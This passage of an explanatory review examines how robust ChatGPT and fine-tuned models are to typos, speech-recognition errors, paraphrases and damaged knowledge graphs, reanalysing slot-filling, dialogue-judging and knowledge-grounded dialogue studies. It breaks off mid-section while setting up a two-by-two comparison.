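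| *DecodingTrust* | AdvGLUE | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | 79.1 → 67.4; 87.6 → 78.2 | Yes |
| *DecodingTrust* | AdvGLUE++, built against Alpaca | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | 49.2 and 55.6 when perturbed | Apparently only for AdvGLUE's items |
| Gupta and colleagues | Typos in statements about tables | GPT-3.5 | 68 → 51; with worked examples, 68 → 63 | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | All letters scrambled in the evidence | GPT-4 | Kept 87.8% of the benefit of the evidence | Yes |
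| Chen and colleagues | Added sentence, MNLI | text-davinci-003 | 64.3 → 34.0 | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Irrelevant sentence in arithmetic | code-davinci-002; text-davinci-003 | 95.0 → 72.4; 80.0 → 68.4 | Yes |
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Median gap between best and worst of 6.4 points; largest 56.2 | No, all formats count equally |
| Zheng and colleagues | Right answer moved to one letter, MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 → between 60.9 and 74.2 | Yes |
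| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Worst and best order of options, commonsense questions | GPT-4 | 84.3 → between 71.7 and 94.6 | Yes |

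## October 2023: noisy user sentences in task-oriented dialogue

In most of the 2023 tests, a model picked a label or answered a question. A booking assistant must also extract details such as the type of food or the day from what a user writes. This task is called slot filling, and misspellings had already made BERT worse at it. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested how well ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 fill slots from noisy sentences.

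### A typo in the detail itself

Suppose a user writes "I want a cheap Jamaican restaurant in the centre". Slot filling should return three values: cheap as the price, Jamaican as the food and centre as the area. The usual score is F1. If $A$ is the number of values in the answer key, $E$ the number the model extracts and $C$ the number it gets right, then

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{E+A}$$

Here is what can happen when the user types "Jamacian":

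| Food as typed | What the model extracts | $C$, $E$, $A$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaican | price: cheap; food: Jamaican; area: centre | 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| Jamacian | price: cheap; area: centre | 2, 2, 3 | 0.80 |
| Jamacian | price: cheap; name: Jamacian; area: centre | 2, 3, 3 | 0.67 |

Misspelling one word in nine lowers the score by a fifth if the model leaves the word out, or by a third if it puts the word in the wrong slot. The second loss is larger because the model both misses a true value and adds a false one. A typo in "want" would probably not lower the score.

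Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* that fine-tuned slot-filling models rely too much on the words that fill the slots, so typos in those words harm their performance most. Changes to the surrounding words can also cause errors. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022) give an example in *PSSAT* in which "i'd like a jamaican restaurant please" becomes "find jamaican plz", and a fine-tuned model mistakes "jamaican plz" for a name.

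These fine-tuned models only mark words in the sentence, but ChatGPT writes the values out and may correct their spelling. "Jamaican" is more useful to a booking system than "Jamacian", but an exact comparison with the user's text would count it as wrong. Dong, Zhao and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT's answers by hand and don't explain how they treated corrected spellings. If they counted them as errors, part of the damage they attribute to typos consists of useful corrections.

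### The Noise-LLM scores

Their test set, Noise-LLM, has two parts. The first comes from *RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for which crowd workers supplied variations of booking and tourist-information dialogues. Peng and colleagues wanted variations that real users produce rather than adversarial inputs. In one dialogue, where a user asks about visiting a college, the version with typos has "Plz tell me addr and postcode", and the version with speech errors has "entrance phi" for "entrance fee" and "postcard" for "postcode".

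Dong and colleagues took 30 clean utterances and 30 with each of five kinds of noise, and annotated the slots by hand. They tested single utterances, although users often spread a request over several turns. For the second part, they used the TextFlint toolkit to add typos, speech-like errors and irrelevant text to SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands. They then combined these three perturbations in pairs and all together, making four mixed perturbations.

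They compared the two OpenAI models, which at first had no worked examples, with two methods for training a slot-filling model to resist noise. NAT (noise-aware training) adds artificially damaged sentences to the training data. PSSAT first trains a language model to fill gaps in Twitter posts, then uses it to rewrite the training sentences in a similarly varied style, and discards rewrites whose labels look unreliable. Training for PSSAT used about 61,000 clean utterances. These are the F1 scores on the first part, in per cent:

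| Input | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | NAT | PSSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.43 | 43.09 | 96.01 | 96.42 |
| Typos | 40.65 | 34.26 | 67.47 | 68.34 |
| Speech errors | 60.00 | 39.34 | 85.23 | 85.65 |
| Paraphrase | 55.56 | 38.42 | 87.73 | 91.54 |
| Simplified wording | 65.54 | 40.12 | 87.32 | 89.73 |
| Verbose wording | 55.56 | 37.18 | 85.41 | 85.82 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that verbose sentences lead ChatGPT to extract too many values, while simplified ones leave it fewer words to mislabel. That is plausible, but the verbose sentences may also contain more information. In *RADDLE*'s verbose version of the college dialogue, the user asks whether paying the fee brings any extras and mentions wanting to visit "this afternoon", neither of which is in the original. Some verbose sentences may therefore have been harder to annotate and answer.

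The paper concludes that "current open-source LLMs" have limited robustness. Both large models it tested were closed OpenAI models, so the results don't support any conclusion about open-source ones.

### A low starting score or a large loss

ChatGPT scored about 27 points below NAT on sentences with typos, but it was already 25 points behind on clean sentences, so typos explain little of the gap. Typos lowered ChatGPT's score by 31 points and NAT's by 29, which is 43% and 30% of their clean scores. Text-davinci-003 lost only 9 points, or 20%, but it got most of the values wrong even on clean sentences, so it would be misleading to call it the most robust of the three.

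Slot labels are partly a matter of convention, which helps explain the low starting scores. In *Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?*, He and Garner (2023) tested ChatGPT on SLURP, a set of voice-assistant commands with 56 slot types. Its F1 was about 13%, compared with 78% for a fine-tuned model. In SLURP, most companies are a "business name", but Uber is a "transport agency" and Northern Rail a "transport name". A model can learn these distinctions from thousands of labelled sentences but could hardly guess them from a short description. He and Garner also checked 100 of ChatGPT's supposed errors, mainly on the easier task of identifying the user's intent, and judged that 79 were not strictly errors.

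Ordinary fine-tuned models are a better comparison for judging whether ChatGPT is unusually sensitive to typos. Liu and colleagues tested one built on BERT, and *DemoNSF* (Dong, Hui and colleagues, 2023) tested T5 and BART, which write out the values as ChatGPT does. All these tests used noisy sentences from *RADDLE*.

| Model | Clean F1 | F1 with typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 96.2 | 67.6 | 28.6 |
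| ChatGPT | 71.4 | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 62.4 | 33.1 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 95.3 | 53.9 | 41.4 |

By this measure, ChatGPT is about as sensitive to noise as models that had learned the task properly. It loses a larger share of its score than BERT or T5 and about the same share as BART.

NAT may be more robust than Noise-LLM suggests. Liu and colleagues, from the same research group, report that NAT-style training raised BERT's score on typos from 67.6 to 78.0. Noise-LLM lists 67.47 for NAT, almost exactly BERT's score without that training. If 78.0 is closer to NAT's real score, NAT lost 18 points, and ChatGPT really was much more fragile than a model trained to handle typos.

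The fine-tuned models also probably answered different test sentences from ChatGPT. Apart from rounding, PSSAT's scores for clean text and four of the kinds of noise match those Dong, Guo and colleagues published for its BERT version in 2022, before the samples of 30 existed. The 2022 paper did not test typos. PSSAT's overall score in Noise-LLM, 88.16, is close to its average for the other four kinds of noise, whereas including typos would lower that average to 84.2.

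Thirty sentences contain few slot values. An F1 of 40.65% requires at least 25 correct values, with extracted and annotated values totaling 123, which suggests about 60 annotated values in each set. If the clean and noisy sentences come from different requests, two scores based on so few values must differ by roughly 17 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT's 31-point loss on typos is well above that threshold. Its 16-point losses on paraphrased and verbose sentences are borderline, and its 6-point loss on simplified ones could easily be due to chance.

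All of this assumes that 40.65 is the score for typos. *DemoNSF* prints the same six ChatGPT scores in the same order but under different column headings, with 40.65 for verbose wording and 65.54 for typos, so one of the two tables must be wrong. The Noise-LLM version is more plausible, because typos did the most damage to every fine-tuned model. *DemoNSF* also lists the perturbations in a different order, so someone could easily have pasted in the old row without rearranging it. But if *DemoNSF* is right, typos lowered ChatGPT's score by only 6 points, and its main weakness is verbose wording.

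### Several kinds of noise at once

On SNIPS, ChatGPT's score fell from 59.65 on clean sentences to 26.11 on sentences that combined typos, speech-like errors and irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on an LSTM, an older type of neural network, after fine-tuning it on clean sentences. For word-level noise, they used synonyms instead of speech-like errors.

| Input | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned LSTM |
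|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.65 | 93.9 |
| Typos | 42.11 | 55.7 |
| Speech-like errors (ChatGPT) or synonyms (LSTM) | 34.83 | 80.8 |
| Irrelevant text | 45.61 | 71.2 |
| All three | 26.11 | 33.0 |
| Share of clean score lost with all three | 56% | 65% |

The LSTM's lead over ChatGPT shrank from 34 points to 7, even though the word-level noise in its test seems to have been milder. A model can do very well on clean commands and still be little better than ChatGPT on very noisy ones. Fine-tuned T5 did better, scoring 47.9 on the similar test in *DemoNSF*.

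ChatGPT's score fell less under all three kinds of noise combined than the separate results would suggest. It kept 71% of its clean score with typos alone, 58% with speech-like errors and 76% with irrelevant text. If these effects were independent, all three together would leave 32%, an F1 of about 19. The actual F1 was 26, so the different kinds of noise probably tend to affect the same values. Typos and irrelevant text together reduced F1 to 26.38, and adding speech-like errors made almost no further difference.

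### Examples in the prompt

Dong and colleagues then added examples to ChatGPT's prompt. Some were whole sentences with their slot values labelled, and others were just values with their labels, such as "Jamaican is food". The examples came from the clean training data, an artificially damaged copy of it, or both. The researchers chose them at random or used a program, SentenceBERT, to retrieve those closest in meaning to the user's sentence. Without examples, ChatGPT's overall score was 57.21.

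| Examples | Source | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Clean | 65.36 | 54.37 |
| Sentences | Damaged | 68.34 | 60.25 |
| Sentences | Both | 62.32 | 58.24 |
| Values only | Clean | 71.55 | 53.42 |
| Values only | Damaged | 65.61 | 61.38 |
| Values only | Both | 63.22 | 62.84 |

The largest improvement was on typos. With random damaged sentences in the prompt, ChatGPT's score on typos rose from 40.65 to 65.04, while its clean score dropped slightly to 68.21, so the gap between clean and misspelled input shrank from 31 points to 3. Most of the gain on typos did not require damaged sentences, since clean sentences in the prompt raised the score to 58.73 and clean values raised it to 62.18. ChatGPT seems to have improved mainly because the prompt made the task clearer, as GPT-3.5 did in Gupta and colleagues' test with statements about tables.

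The gains are somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues picked the best of several set-ups by their scores on the test itself. The paper also misreports a result for speech errors. With clean values as examples, ChatGPT's score fell from 60.00 to 55.39, but the paper prints this as a gain of 4.6.

Random examples scored higher overall than retrieved ones in all six comparisons. Dong and colleagues explain that noisy sentences have little in common with any of the examples (a similarity below 0.4), so retrieval doesn't find good matches, while random selection at least provides variety. This can't be the whole explanation, because retrieval also did badly on clean input. With clean example sentences, ChatGPT scored 76.92 on clean input when the examples were random and 56.49 when they were retrieved, which is worse than its score with no examples.

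The lack of variety in the retrieved examples may matter more than the failure to find a match. The ten sentences closest to a question about train times will mostly be about train times, and may not show how to label a hotel or a type of food. A model that sees only a few labels might overuse them. This would also fit the finding that retrieval improved with more examples while random selection levelled off.

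Retrieved examples can help a model that has trained with them. *DemoNSF* trained T5 to restore damaged sentences, fill in missing slot values and identify the kind of noise in a sentence. It then fine-tuned the model with two damaged retrieved examples in front of each input. The model's F1 on typos rose from 62.4 to 76.6, with no loss on clean text. Fine-tuning with the damaged examples alone gave 76.4, so the extra training tasks added almost nothing for typos, although they helped with simplified sentences and speech errors.

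In the mixed-noise tests on SNIPS, giving ChatGPT examples raised its scores but did not make it noticeably more robust. Its best set-up scored 67.18 on clean commands and 30.67 on commands with all three kinds of noise, a drop of 54%, compared with 56% without examples.

### Speech-recognition errors

A speech recogniser usually replaces a word with another real word, so the result may look like a normal sentence about something else. In *How ChatGPT is Robust for Spoken Language Understanding?*, presented at the Interspeech conference in August 2023, Li, Chen and Yu gave ChatGPT the output of real recognisers. In one test, a synthetic voice read passages aloud and a recogniser transcribed them with a word error rate of 23% (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken). Given 947 questions in clean text, ChatGPT answered 94.7% correctly from the original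 passages and 82.4% from the transcripts.

In the other test, people read sentences from five classification tasks aloud, and background noise and echo made some of the recordings harder to transcribe. The averages over the five tasks show how the damage grows:

| Recording | Average word error rate (%) | ChatGPT's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0 | 80.4 |
| Low noise | 15 | 79.5 |
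| Medium noise | 26 | 71.9 |
| High noise | 31 | 68.6 |

ChatGPT lost less than a point when the recogniser got about one word in seven wrong, and 8 points when it got one in four wrong. The loss therefore depends heavily on the recogniser's quality, and a result from one recogniser may not hold for another.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. In a sample of the passage questions, 86% of errors in numbers had no effect on ChatGPT's answer, compared with 53% of errors in names. They conclude that ChatGPT is robust to errors in numbers, run-together words and inserted words. Their figures for the classification tasks support this only for numbers, since run-together and inserted words affected ChatGPT slightly more often than wrong names did.

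In one of their examples, the recogniser turned "Thomas Commerford Martin", a magazine editor in 1888, into "thomas comer for the margin", and ChatGPT supplied the correct name. In another, "Tesla's father" became "kesslers father", and ChatGPT replied that the passage was about someone called Kessler and asked for the correct text. The question about Martin contained his full name, and ChatGPT may also have known of him from its training. A booking system has neither source of help when a caller gives an unusual surname or the name of a small hotel.

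ChatGPT did worse on spoken commands than the low-noise result above would suggest. He and Garner found that its accuracy in identifying the intent of SLURP commands fell from 83.9% with correct transcripts to 74.0% with speech recognition output that had a word error rate of 17%. The prompt had warned ChatGPT about recognition errors, but short commands contain few other words from which to work out a misrecognised one.

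Asking a model to correct the transcript first did not reliably help. On 1,000 faulty transcripts, GPT-3.5's corrections increased the word error rate from 25.6% to 32.4%. The sentences became more fluent, but the wrong words often remained. He and Garner suspect that training on text gives a model little information about how words sound. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to identify 50 well-known places from their Japanese or Chinese names in Latin letters, such as "Nyūyōku" for New York. It got 46% of the Japanese names and 10% of the Chinese ones right. GPT-4 later got all the Chinese names right, so not all text models had this weakness, but it still often made mistakes when correcting transcripts.

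Names are also a problem for dedicated dialogue systems. Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023), in *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn*, analysed systems that track a user's requirements during a spoken booking. They identify errors in slots without a fixed list of values as the main thing to fix for spoken systems to match typed ones. *Speak & Spell* (2024) describes how to produce such errors for training by having a language model imitate a speech recogniser and corrupt the important words in particular. In one example, "a vegetarian restaurant" becomes "a veggie tarian restroom".

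Training on simulated errors doesn't always help. A small T5 model fine-tuned on written booking dialogues got every detail right in 21.2% of turns when people read the users' lines aloud. Fine-tuning on the same dialogues with simulated recognition errors lowered this to 19.1%, and concentrating extra errors on the slot values raised it only to 20.1%. GPT-2's replies did improve with such training. When speakers had paraphrased the requests, judges found 19 of 20 replies appropriate, up from 16, but a difference of three replies is weak evidence.

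Larger models and external knowledge look more promising for slot filling. In *Speech-based Slot Filling using Large Language Models*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for noisy transcripts and added external knowledge to its input. With limited training data, it scored 8.3 F1 points higher than Flan-T5-base. Flan-T5-base is a much smaller model, so the gain may come from size as well as from the method.

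Some reports of robustness to speech errors rely on measures that would not detect a wrong booking. *ESPnet-SDS* (2025), which presents a toolkit for spoken dialogue systems, describes two small models, LLaMA 3.2-1B and SmolLM v2-1.7B, as generally robust to recognition errors earlier in a conversation. It bases this on automatic measures of the replies, such as how varied they are, but a reply about the wrong restaurant can score just as well on variety. SmolLM's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, also worsened from 114 to 285.

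### ChatGPT as a judge of damaged dialogue

Researchers also use ChatGPT to judge conversations, which raises the question of whether it notices when something is wrong with them. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, deliberately damaged replies and whole dialogues, mostly casual conversation, and had seven models rate them before and after. These changes are meant to make the dialogue worse, so a good judge should react to them. If $q_i$ is the rating of the original, $p_i$ the rating of the damaged version and $\theta$ a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, the detection rate is

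$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[q_i-p_i>\theta]$$

ChatGPT rated each item five times on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average. Its detection rate averaged 22.5% for damaged replies and 22.2% for damaged dialogues. PaLM 2, a Google model, averaged 40.1% and 34.9%. The results depended heavily on the type of damage:

| Damage | Quality rated | ChatGPT (%) | PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
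| Random reply | Relevance | 39.1 | 62.3 |
| Reply that contradicts the conversation | Relevance | 10.2 | 52.9 |
| Turns in the wrong order | Coherence | 53.5 | 44.0 |
| Turns swapped for others | Coherence | 73.0 | 49.0 |
| Speaker contradicts themselves | Engagingness | 7.5 | 36.5 |
| Missing content | Informativeness | 4.0 | 35.5 |

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT missed the problem. If someone says they have no pets and later talks about their dog, the second remark may still be a relevant answer to a question about dogs, so a judge rating only relevance has no reason to lower its score. ChatGPT did best on coherence, where it was rating the quality that the change had damaged. Mismatched questions can't explain all of its failures, because removing content should make a dialogue less informative, yet ChatGPT's rating fell by more than the threshold in only 4% of those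 cases.

The comparison between models is less certain. The open models' ratings were probabilities between 0 and 1. Unless the researchers first converted the scores, a threshold of 0.2 is far stricter on that scale than on a scale from 1 to 5. It would also help to know how often ChatGPT's rating of an unchanged dialogue drops by 0.2 from one set of five ratings to the next.

These results matter for robustness tests that use a language-model judge, such as Huang and colleagues' count of ties between replies to clean and perturbed questions. A judge that overlooks contradictions or missing content will declare too many ties, which makes the tested model look more robust than it is. A judge may spot such defects more easily when it sees both replies side by side, but Zhang and colleagues tested only separate ratings.

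## January 2024: the claim about knowledge-enhanced dialogue models

Fluent replies can contain wrong facts, so developers often connect a dialogue system to an outside store of knowledge, such as a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph records facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Jane Austen, born in, Steventon). The pretrained language model inside such a system is called its backbone. If the backbone tolerates typos, the whole system may too, but the added parts may have weaknesses of their own.

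Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning* that studies show "the robustness of knowledge-enhanced LLM [large language model] is also limited". The paper, which appeared in January 2024, cites three studies for this and then reports a test of its own. Its first author, Jiaan Wang, is not the Jindong Wang who led the February 2023 test of ChatGPT.

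### From a question to a reply

Suppose a user asks which novel by Jane Austen to read first. A typical system works in five steps:

1. It finds the entities in the conversation, here "Jane Austen".
2. It fetches triples about them from the graph.
3. It encodes the triples, turning each into a list of numbers.
4. It fuses these numbers with its encoding of the conversation.
5. It generates a reply from the combined information.

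Most of what a system could fetch is useless. Kang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, found that 87% of the facts directly linked to the entities in one set of dialogues were irrelevant to the conversation. Austen's birthplace, for instance, doesn't help anyone choose a novel. Their system, SURGE, scores each candidate triple $z$ against the conversation $x$:

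$$p(z\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big(d(z)^{\top}s(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ and $s$ turn the triple and the conversation into lists of numbers, and training makes the product of the two lists large when the triple is useful for the reply.

The easiest way to combine the chosen triples with the conversation is to write them out as text in front of it, but the reply could then change if the same facts were reordered or if (Austen, wrote, *Emma*) were written as (*Emma*, author, Austen). SURGE avoids this by listing each entity once, in a fixed order, and adjusting its embedding according to its links in the graph.

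The model that Wang and colleagues built encodes the conversation with BART, the same kind of model that had lost 41 points on misspelled booking requests in the slot-filling tests. A separate program gives every entity and relation 200 numbers, so a triple has 600. The model then compares each triple $k$ with every position $j$ in the encoded conversation $H$:

$$h_k^{c}=\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{Q(h_k)\cdot K(H_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)V(H_j)$$

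$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned transformations, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The decoder, which generates the reply, uses both $H$ and these fused results.

In this formula, the triple only sets the weights, while the content $V(H_j)$ comes from the conversation. As written, the formula would let a fact increase the model's attention to something the user had said, but not supply the title of a novel that nobody had mentioned. The formula may be missing a term that adds the triple's own numbers back in.

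The paper's model also skips the first two steps, because the datasets list the relevant triples for each dialogue. In a working system, a misspelled name might prevent the lookup, which could not happen in the paper's test.

### The three citations

The first citation, *KTGAT: Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-enhanced Text Generation via Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2023), is clearly relevant. Proposing a way to improve robustness implies that these models could be more robust. But adversarial training can also help models that have no external knowledge, so a gain from it would not show whether the weakness came from the added knowledge or from the backbone model. Text generation also covers more than dialogue.

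In the second paper, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT can grade text written by other programs. ("NLG" is natural language generation.) They had it score summaries, stories and descriptions of structured data, and compared its scores with human ratings. They did not connect ChatGPT to a knowledge source or add noise to the texts.

Their result most relevant to robustness is that the prompt affected the quality of ChatGPT's grading. On stories, the correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.51 when it graded from 0 to 100 and 0.47 when it gave one to five stars. When the researchers added a human-written story for comparison, the correlation with the 0-to-100 scores fell to 0.41. The change of scale resembles a perturbation but made little difference. The larger drop came from giving ChatGPT extra material to consider.

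The third paper, *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Summarization via Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), compared how well several models and prompts summarised English texts in Chinese or German, using 50 documents from each test set. ChatGPT's Chinese summaries of news reports averaged 184 tokens (fragments of text), against 36 for the reference summaries. A follow-up request to shorten them reduced the average to 66 and raised the overlap with the references from 14.2 to 22.1. These results do not concern noisy input or external knowledge. The paper uses "limited" to describe the ability of some openly available models to summarise and translate at once.

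Jiaan Wang is the first author of both these papers, and two other authors of the 2024 paper, Jianfeng Qu and Zhixu Li, also worked on them. The team may have meant to cite the two papers as examples of recent work on large models, or may have picked the wrong entries from their bibliography. But no other entry would have fitted better. The only other 2023 papers by a Wang in the reference list are the February test of ChatGPT, which they cite in the previous sentence, and a paper about building a Chinese knowledge graph.

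Wang and colleagues also say they are the first to study the robustness of knowledge-grounded dialogue models. If they are right, none of the three cited works can have established the claim for dialogue. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' earlier system, *RoKGDS*, has "robust" in its name, but they use the word to mean performance in unfamiliar scenarios. The citations therefore give the claim little support, and the 2024 paper's experiment is much better evidence.

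### How EnCo trains a model

The paper's remedy is EnCo, short for entity-based contrastive learning. It gives the model altered copies of each training dialogue, some with the same meaning and some with a different one:

| Version | Conversation | Triple in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Do you know Leonardo? | (Leonardo, acted in, *Titanic*) |
| Positive copy | Have you heard of Leonardo? | Same, or missing |
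| Negative copy | Do you know Spielberg? | (Spielberg, acted in, *Titanic*) |

To make the copies, a program first marks the names of people, films and other entities in the conversation. For a positive copy, a second model paraphrases each utterance but leaves the marked names unchanged. The program also removes up to 15% of the triples at random, so the model learns to work with incomplete knowledge.

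Wang and colleagues added the marks because their paraphrasing model sometimes replaced a name with a similar one, which changed the meaning. They trained the model only on Chinese sentence pairs in which both sentences contained the same entities, about 6.5 million of the original 22 million pairs.

For a negative copy, each entity has a 30% chance of being altered. Of these alterations, 80% replace the entity with another of the same type, 10% replace it with one of a different type and 10% delete it. The program makes the same changes in the graph so that the model can't identify a negative copy just from mismatched names in the conversation and the graph.

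Each training dialogue gets five positive and five negative copies. The model learns to write the reference reply from the original and the positive copies, while a contrastive loss trains it to encode the original more like the positive copies than like the negative ones. If $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the encodings of the original, a positive and a negative conversation, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}=-\sum_{h^+}\sum_{h^-}\log\frac{e^{\,h\cdot h^+}}{e^{\,h\cdot h^+}+e^{\,h\cdot h^-}}$$

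Each of the 25 pairs contributes $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to the loss, where $m=h\cdot h^+-h\cdot h^-$ is the margin by which the positive copy is closer. The contribution is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training adds this loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary penalties for wrong replies.

The model learns from the positive copies to ignore changes of wording, and from the negative copies to notice changes of name, as a travel assistant must to tell San Jose from San Juan. According to the formulas, however, the graphs of the negative copies have no effect on training, because the contrastive loss compares only conversations and the model never has to write a reply for a negative copy. Either the formulas are incomplete or the care taken over those graphs made no difference.

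### Eight kinds of noise

The robustness test uses DuConv, a dataset that Wu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (2019). It contains roughly 30,000 dialogues about films and entertainment, in which one speaker receives a knowledge graph and a goal and leads the conversation from topic to topic. Wang and colleagues damaged the test set in eight ways, six affecting the conversation and two the graph.

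To create the most realistic kind of noise, annotators added misspellings, abbreviations and similar slips to 20 dialogues. Given one of these noisy dialogues as an example, ChatGPT then produced a noisy version of a test dialogue.

The table gives BLEU-1 scores, the percentage of words in the model's reply that also occur in the reference reply, with a deduction for replies that are too short. Both models use BART with the knowledge graph, and EnCo adds the special training.

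| Noise | BART with knowledge | Points lost | EnCo | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.91 | – | 40.10 | – |
| 30% of words deleted | 34.10 | 4.8 | 36.03 | 4.1 |
| 30% of words replaced at random | 32.37 | 6.5 | 34.49 | 5.6 |
| 30% of nouns replaced with synonyms | 33.50 | 5.4 | 35.49 | 4.6 |
| 30% of utterances deleted, except the last | 34.03 | 4.9 | 35.10 | 5.0 |
| Paraphrase | 33.29 | 5.6 | 35.33 | 4.8 |
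| Noise written by ChatGPT | 31.58 | 7.3 | 34.07 | 6.0 |
| 30% of graph entities deleted | 32.91 | 6.0 | 37.42 | 2.7 |
| 30% of graph entities replaced | 31.77 | 7.1 | 36.11 | 4.0 |

EnCo scored higher in every row, but it was already 1.2 points ahead without noise. Averaged over the six kinds of conversation noise, it lost 5.0 points and the other model 5.8, so the special training made only a small difference to robustness to this noise. Its advantage was much clearer when the graph was damaged, where it lost an average of 3.3 points and the other model 6.6. Training with missing triples may have made it depend less on any single fact.

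EnCo should have had its clearest advantage on paraphrases, because the same model wrote both the test paraphrases and the ones used to train EnCo. But EnCo's loss was only 0.8 points smaller. Paraphrases from another source would be a fairer test, and EnCo might do worse on them.

Deleting 30% of the words, or replacing them at random, also removes information that the reply may need, so even a person would do worse. Synonyms, paraphrases and noise generated by ChatGPT are closer to perturbations that preserve meaning, though Wang and colleagues don't report checking that the altered dialogues did so.

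It is hard to say which part of EnCo improved robustness. Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive loss in one experiment and the training on positive copies in another, and BLEU-1 on dialogues about music fell from 39.4 to 36.0 and 36.6. Both parts therefore help on clean input, but the paper has no such results for noisy input. (The caption of these results names DuConv, but the scores belong to another dataset, KdConv.)

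### A damaged graph compared with no graph

Wang and colleagues also ran BART without a knowledge graph on clean DuConv conversations, where it scored 36.54, but not on noisy ones. Their results therefore can't show whether the system's weakness to the six kinds of conversation noise came from BART or from adding the graph.

The two kinds of graph noise, however, leave the conversation clean, so they don't affect a model without a graph. BART without knowledge would still score 36.54. With knowledge, it scored 32.91 when entities were missing from the graph and 31.77 when they had been replaced, so in both cases it would have done better without the graph. HRED, an older type of network without BART's pretraining, shows the same pattern, scoring 32.71 without knowledge, 34.67 with an intact graph and 27.52 with replaced entities.

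The knowledge thus made these systems vulnerable in a way their backbones were not. The test was severe, however: a triple contains two entities, so replacing 30% of entities spoils about half of all triples. An intact graph raised BART's score by 2.4 points, and replacing entities then lowered it by 7.1. If the loss grew in proportion to the share of entities replaced, the graph would stop helping at about 10%, or roughly one spoiled triple in five. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the loss is proportional. EnCo with replaced entities scored 36.11, almost the same as BART alone.

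Another study offers some evidence that BART itself is fragile when conversations are noisy. In *Precisely the Point*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it without a knowledge graph on summaries, descriptions of tables and dialogue. They altered the inputs with a word-replacement program like those behind AdvGLUE, but aimed at lowering BLEU. In one news report, the program changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "no injuries" to "no accident". BART had correctly summarised the original report as a crash in which nobody was hurt, but after the changes it wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one had landed safely on its roof. The altered text justifies more than one aeroplane, but BART invented the detail about the roof.

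On 2,000 dialogue items, the perplexity of the reference reply worsened from 10.3 to 12.0. BART ranked a reply consistent with the conversation first 37.6% of the time before the changes and 35.6% after. This ranking measure is not very informative, because half the candidates were consistent, so guessing would have given 50%.

BART therefore had a weakness that models built on it could inherit. But these figures can't replace the missing DuConv run. They come from different data and measures, and from input changes that a program selected because they hurt performance.

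### Overlap with one reply

If a user asks about an actor, "She was in *Titanic*" and "She won an Oscar in 2009" may both be good replies, but BLEU counts only words that appear in the single reference reply. It also scores a reply nearly full marks if it differs from the reference only in the film's name, the word that matters most.

In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, one of the papers cited for the robustness claim, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between human ratings of stories and ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap. This is a reason for caution about using such measures on conversations, because a conversation, like a story, can have many good continuations.

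BLEU may also exaggerate the effect of harmless changes. Paraphrasing the conversation lowered the BLEU score of BART with knowledge more than deleting 30% of the words did, which is odd if the drop came from the model misunderstanding the conversation. Replies often reuse words from the conversation, so a sensible reply to a paraphrase may use the new words and no longer overlap with a reference written for the original.

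On clean DuConv text, perplexity ranks the models in the reverse order to BLEU. The perplexity of the reference replies, where lower is better, was 3.2 for BART, 3.9 for BART with knowledge and 5.6 for EnCo. Five students rated replies to 200 samples and preferred EnCo's, but the paper mentions no human ratings of replies to noisy conversations.

At least one pair of figures looks wrong. When words were missing from the conversation, HRED's BLEU-1 fell from 34.67 to 29.89, but its BLEU-2, which combines matches of single words and of two-word sequences, barely changed, from 19.81 to 19.63. For both changes to be right, two-word matches would have had to become more common as single-word matches became rarer, so a misprint seems more likely.

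Kang and colleagues argue that BLEU cannot measure how faithfully a reply reflects the knowledge behind it, and propose a different check. A question-answering program is given a question about a fact in the knowledge graph and looks for the answer in the generated reply. The reply passes if it contains any correct answer, whatever its wording.

### The two-by-two experiment

To find out whether added knowledge changes robustness to noisy conversations, researchers need four scores, with and without knowledge and on clean and noisy input. For the noise written by ChatGPT, the DuConv test provides three of them:

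| | Clean conversation | Noisy conversation |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 36.54 | Not tested |
| BART with knowledge | 38.91 | 31.58 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two losses:

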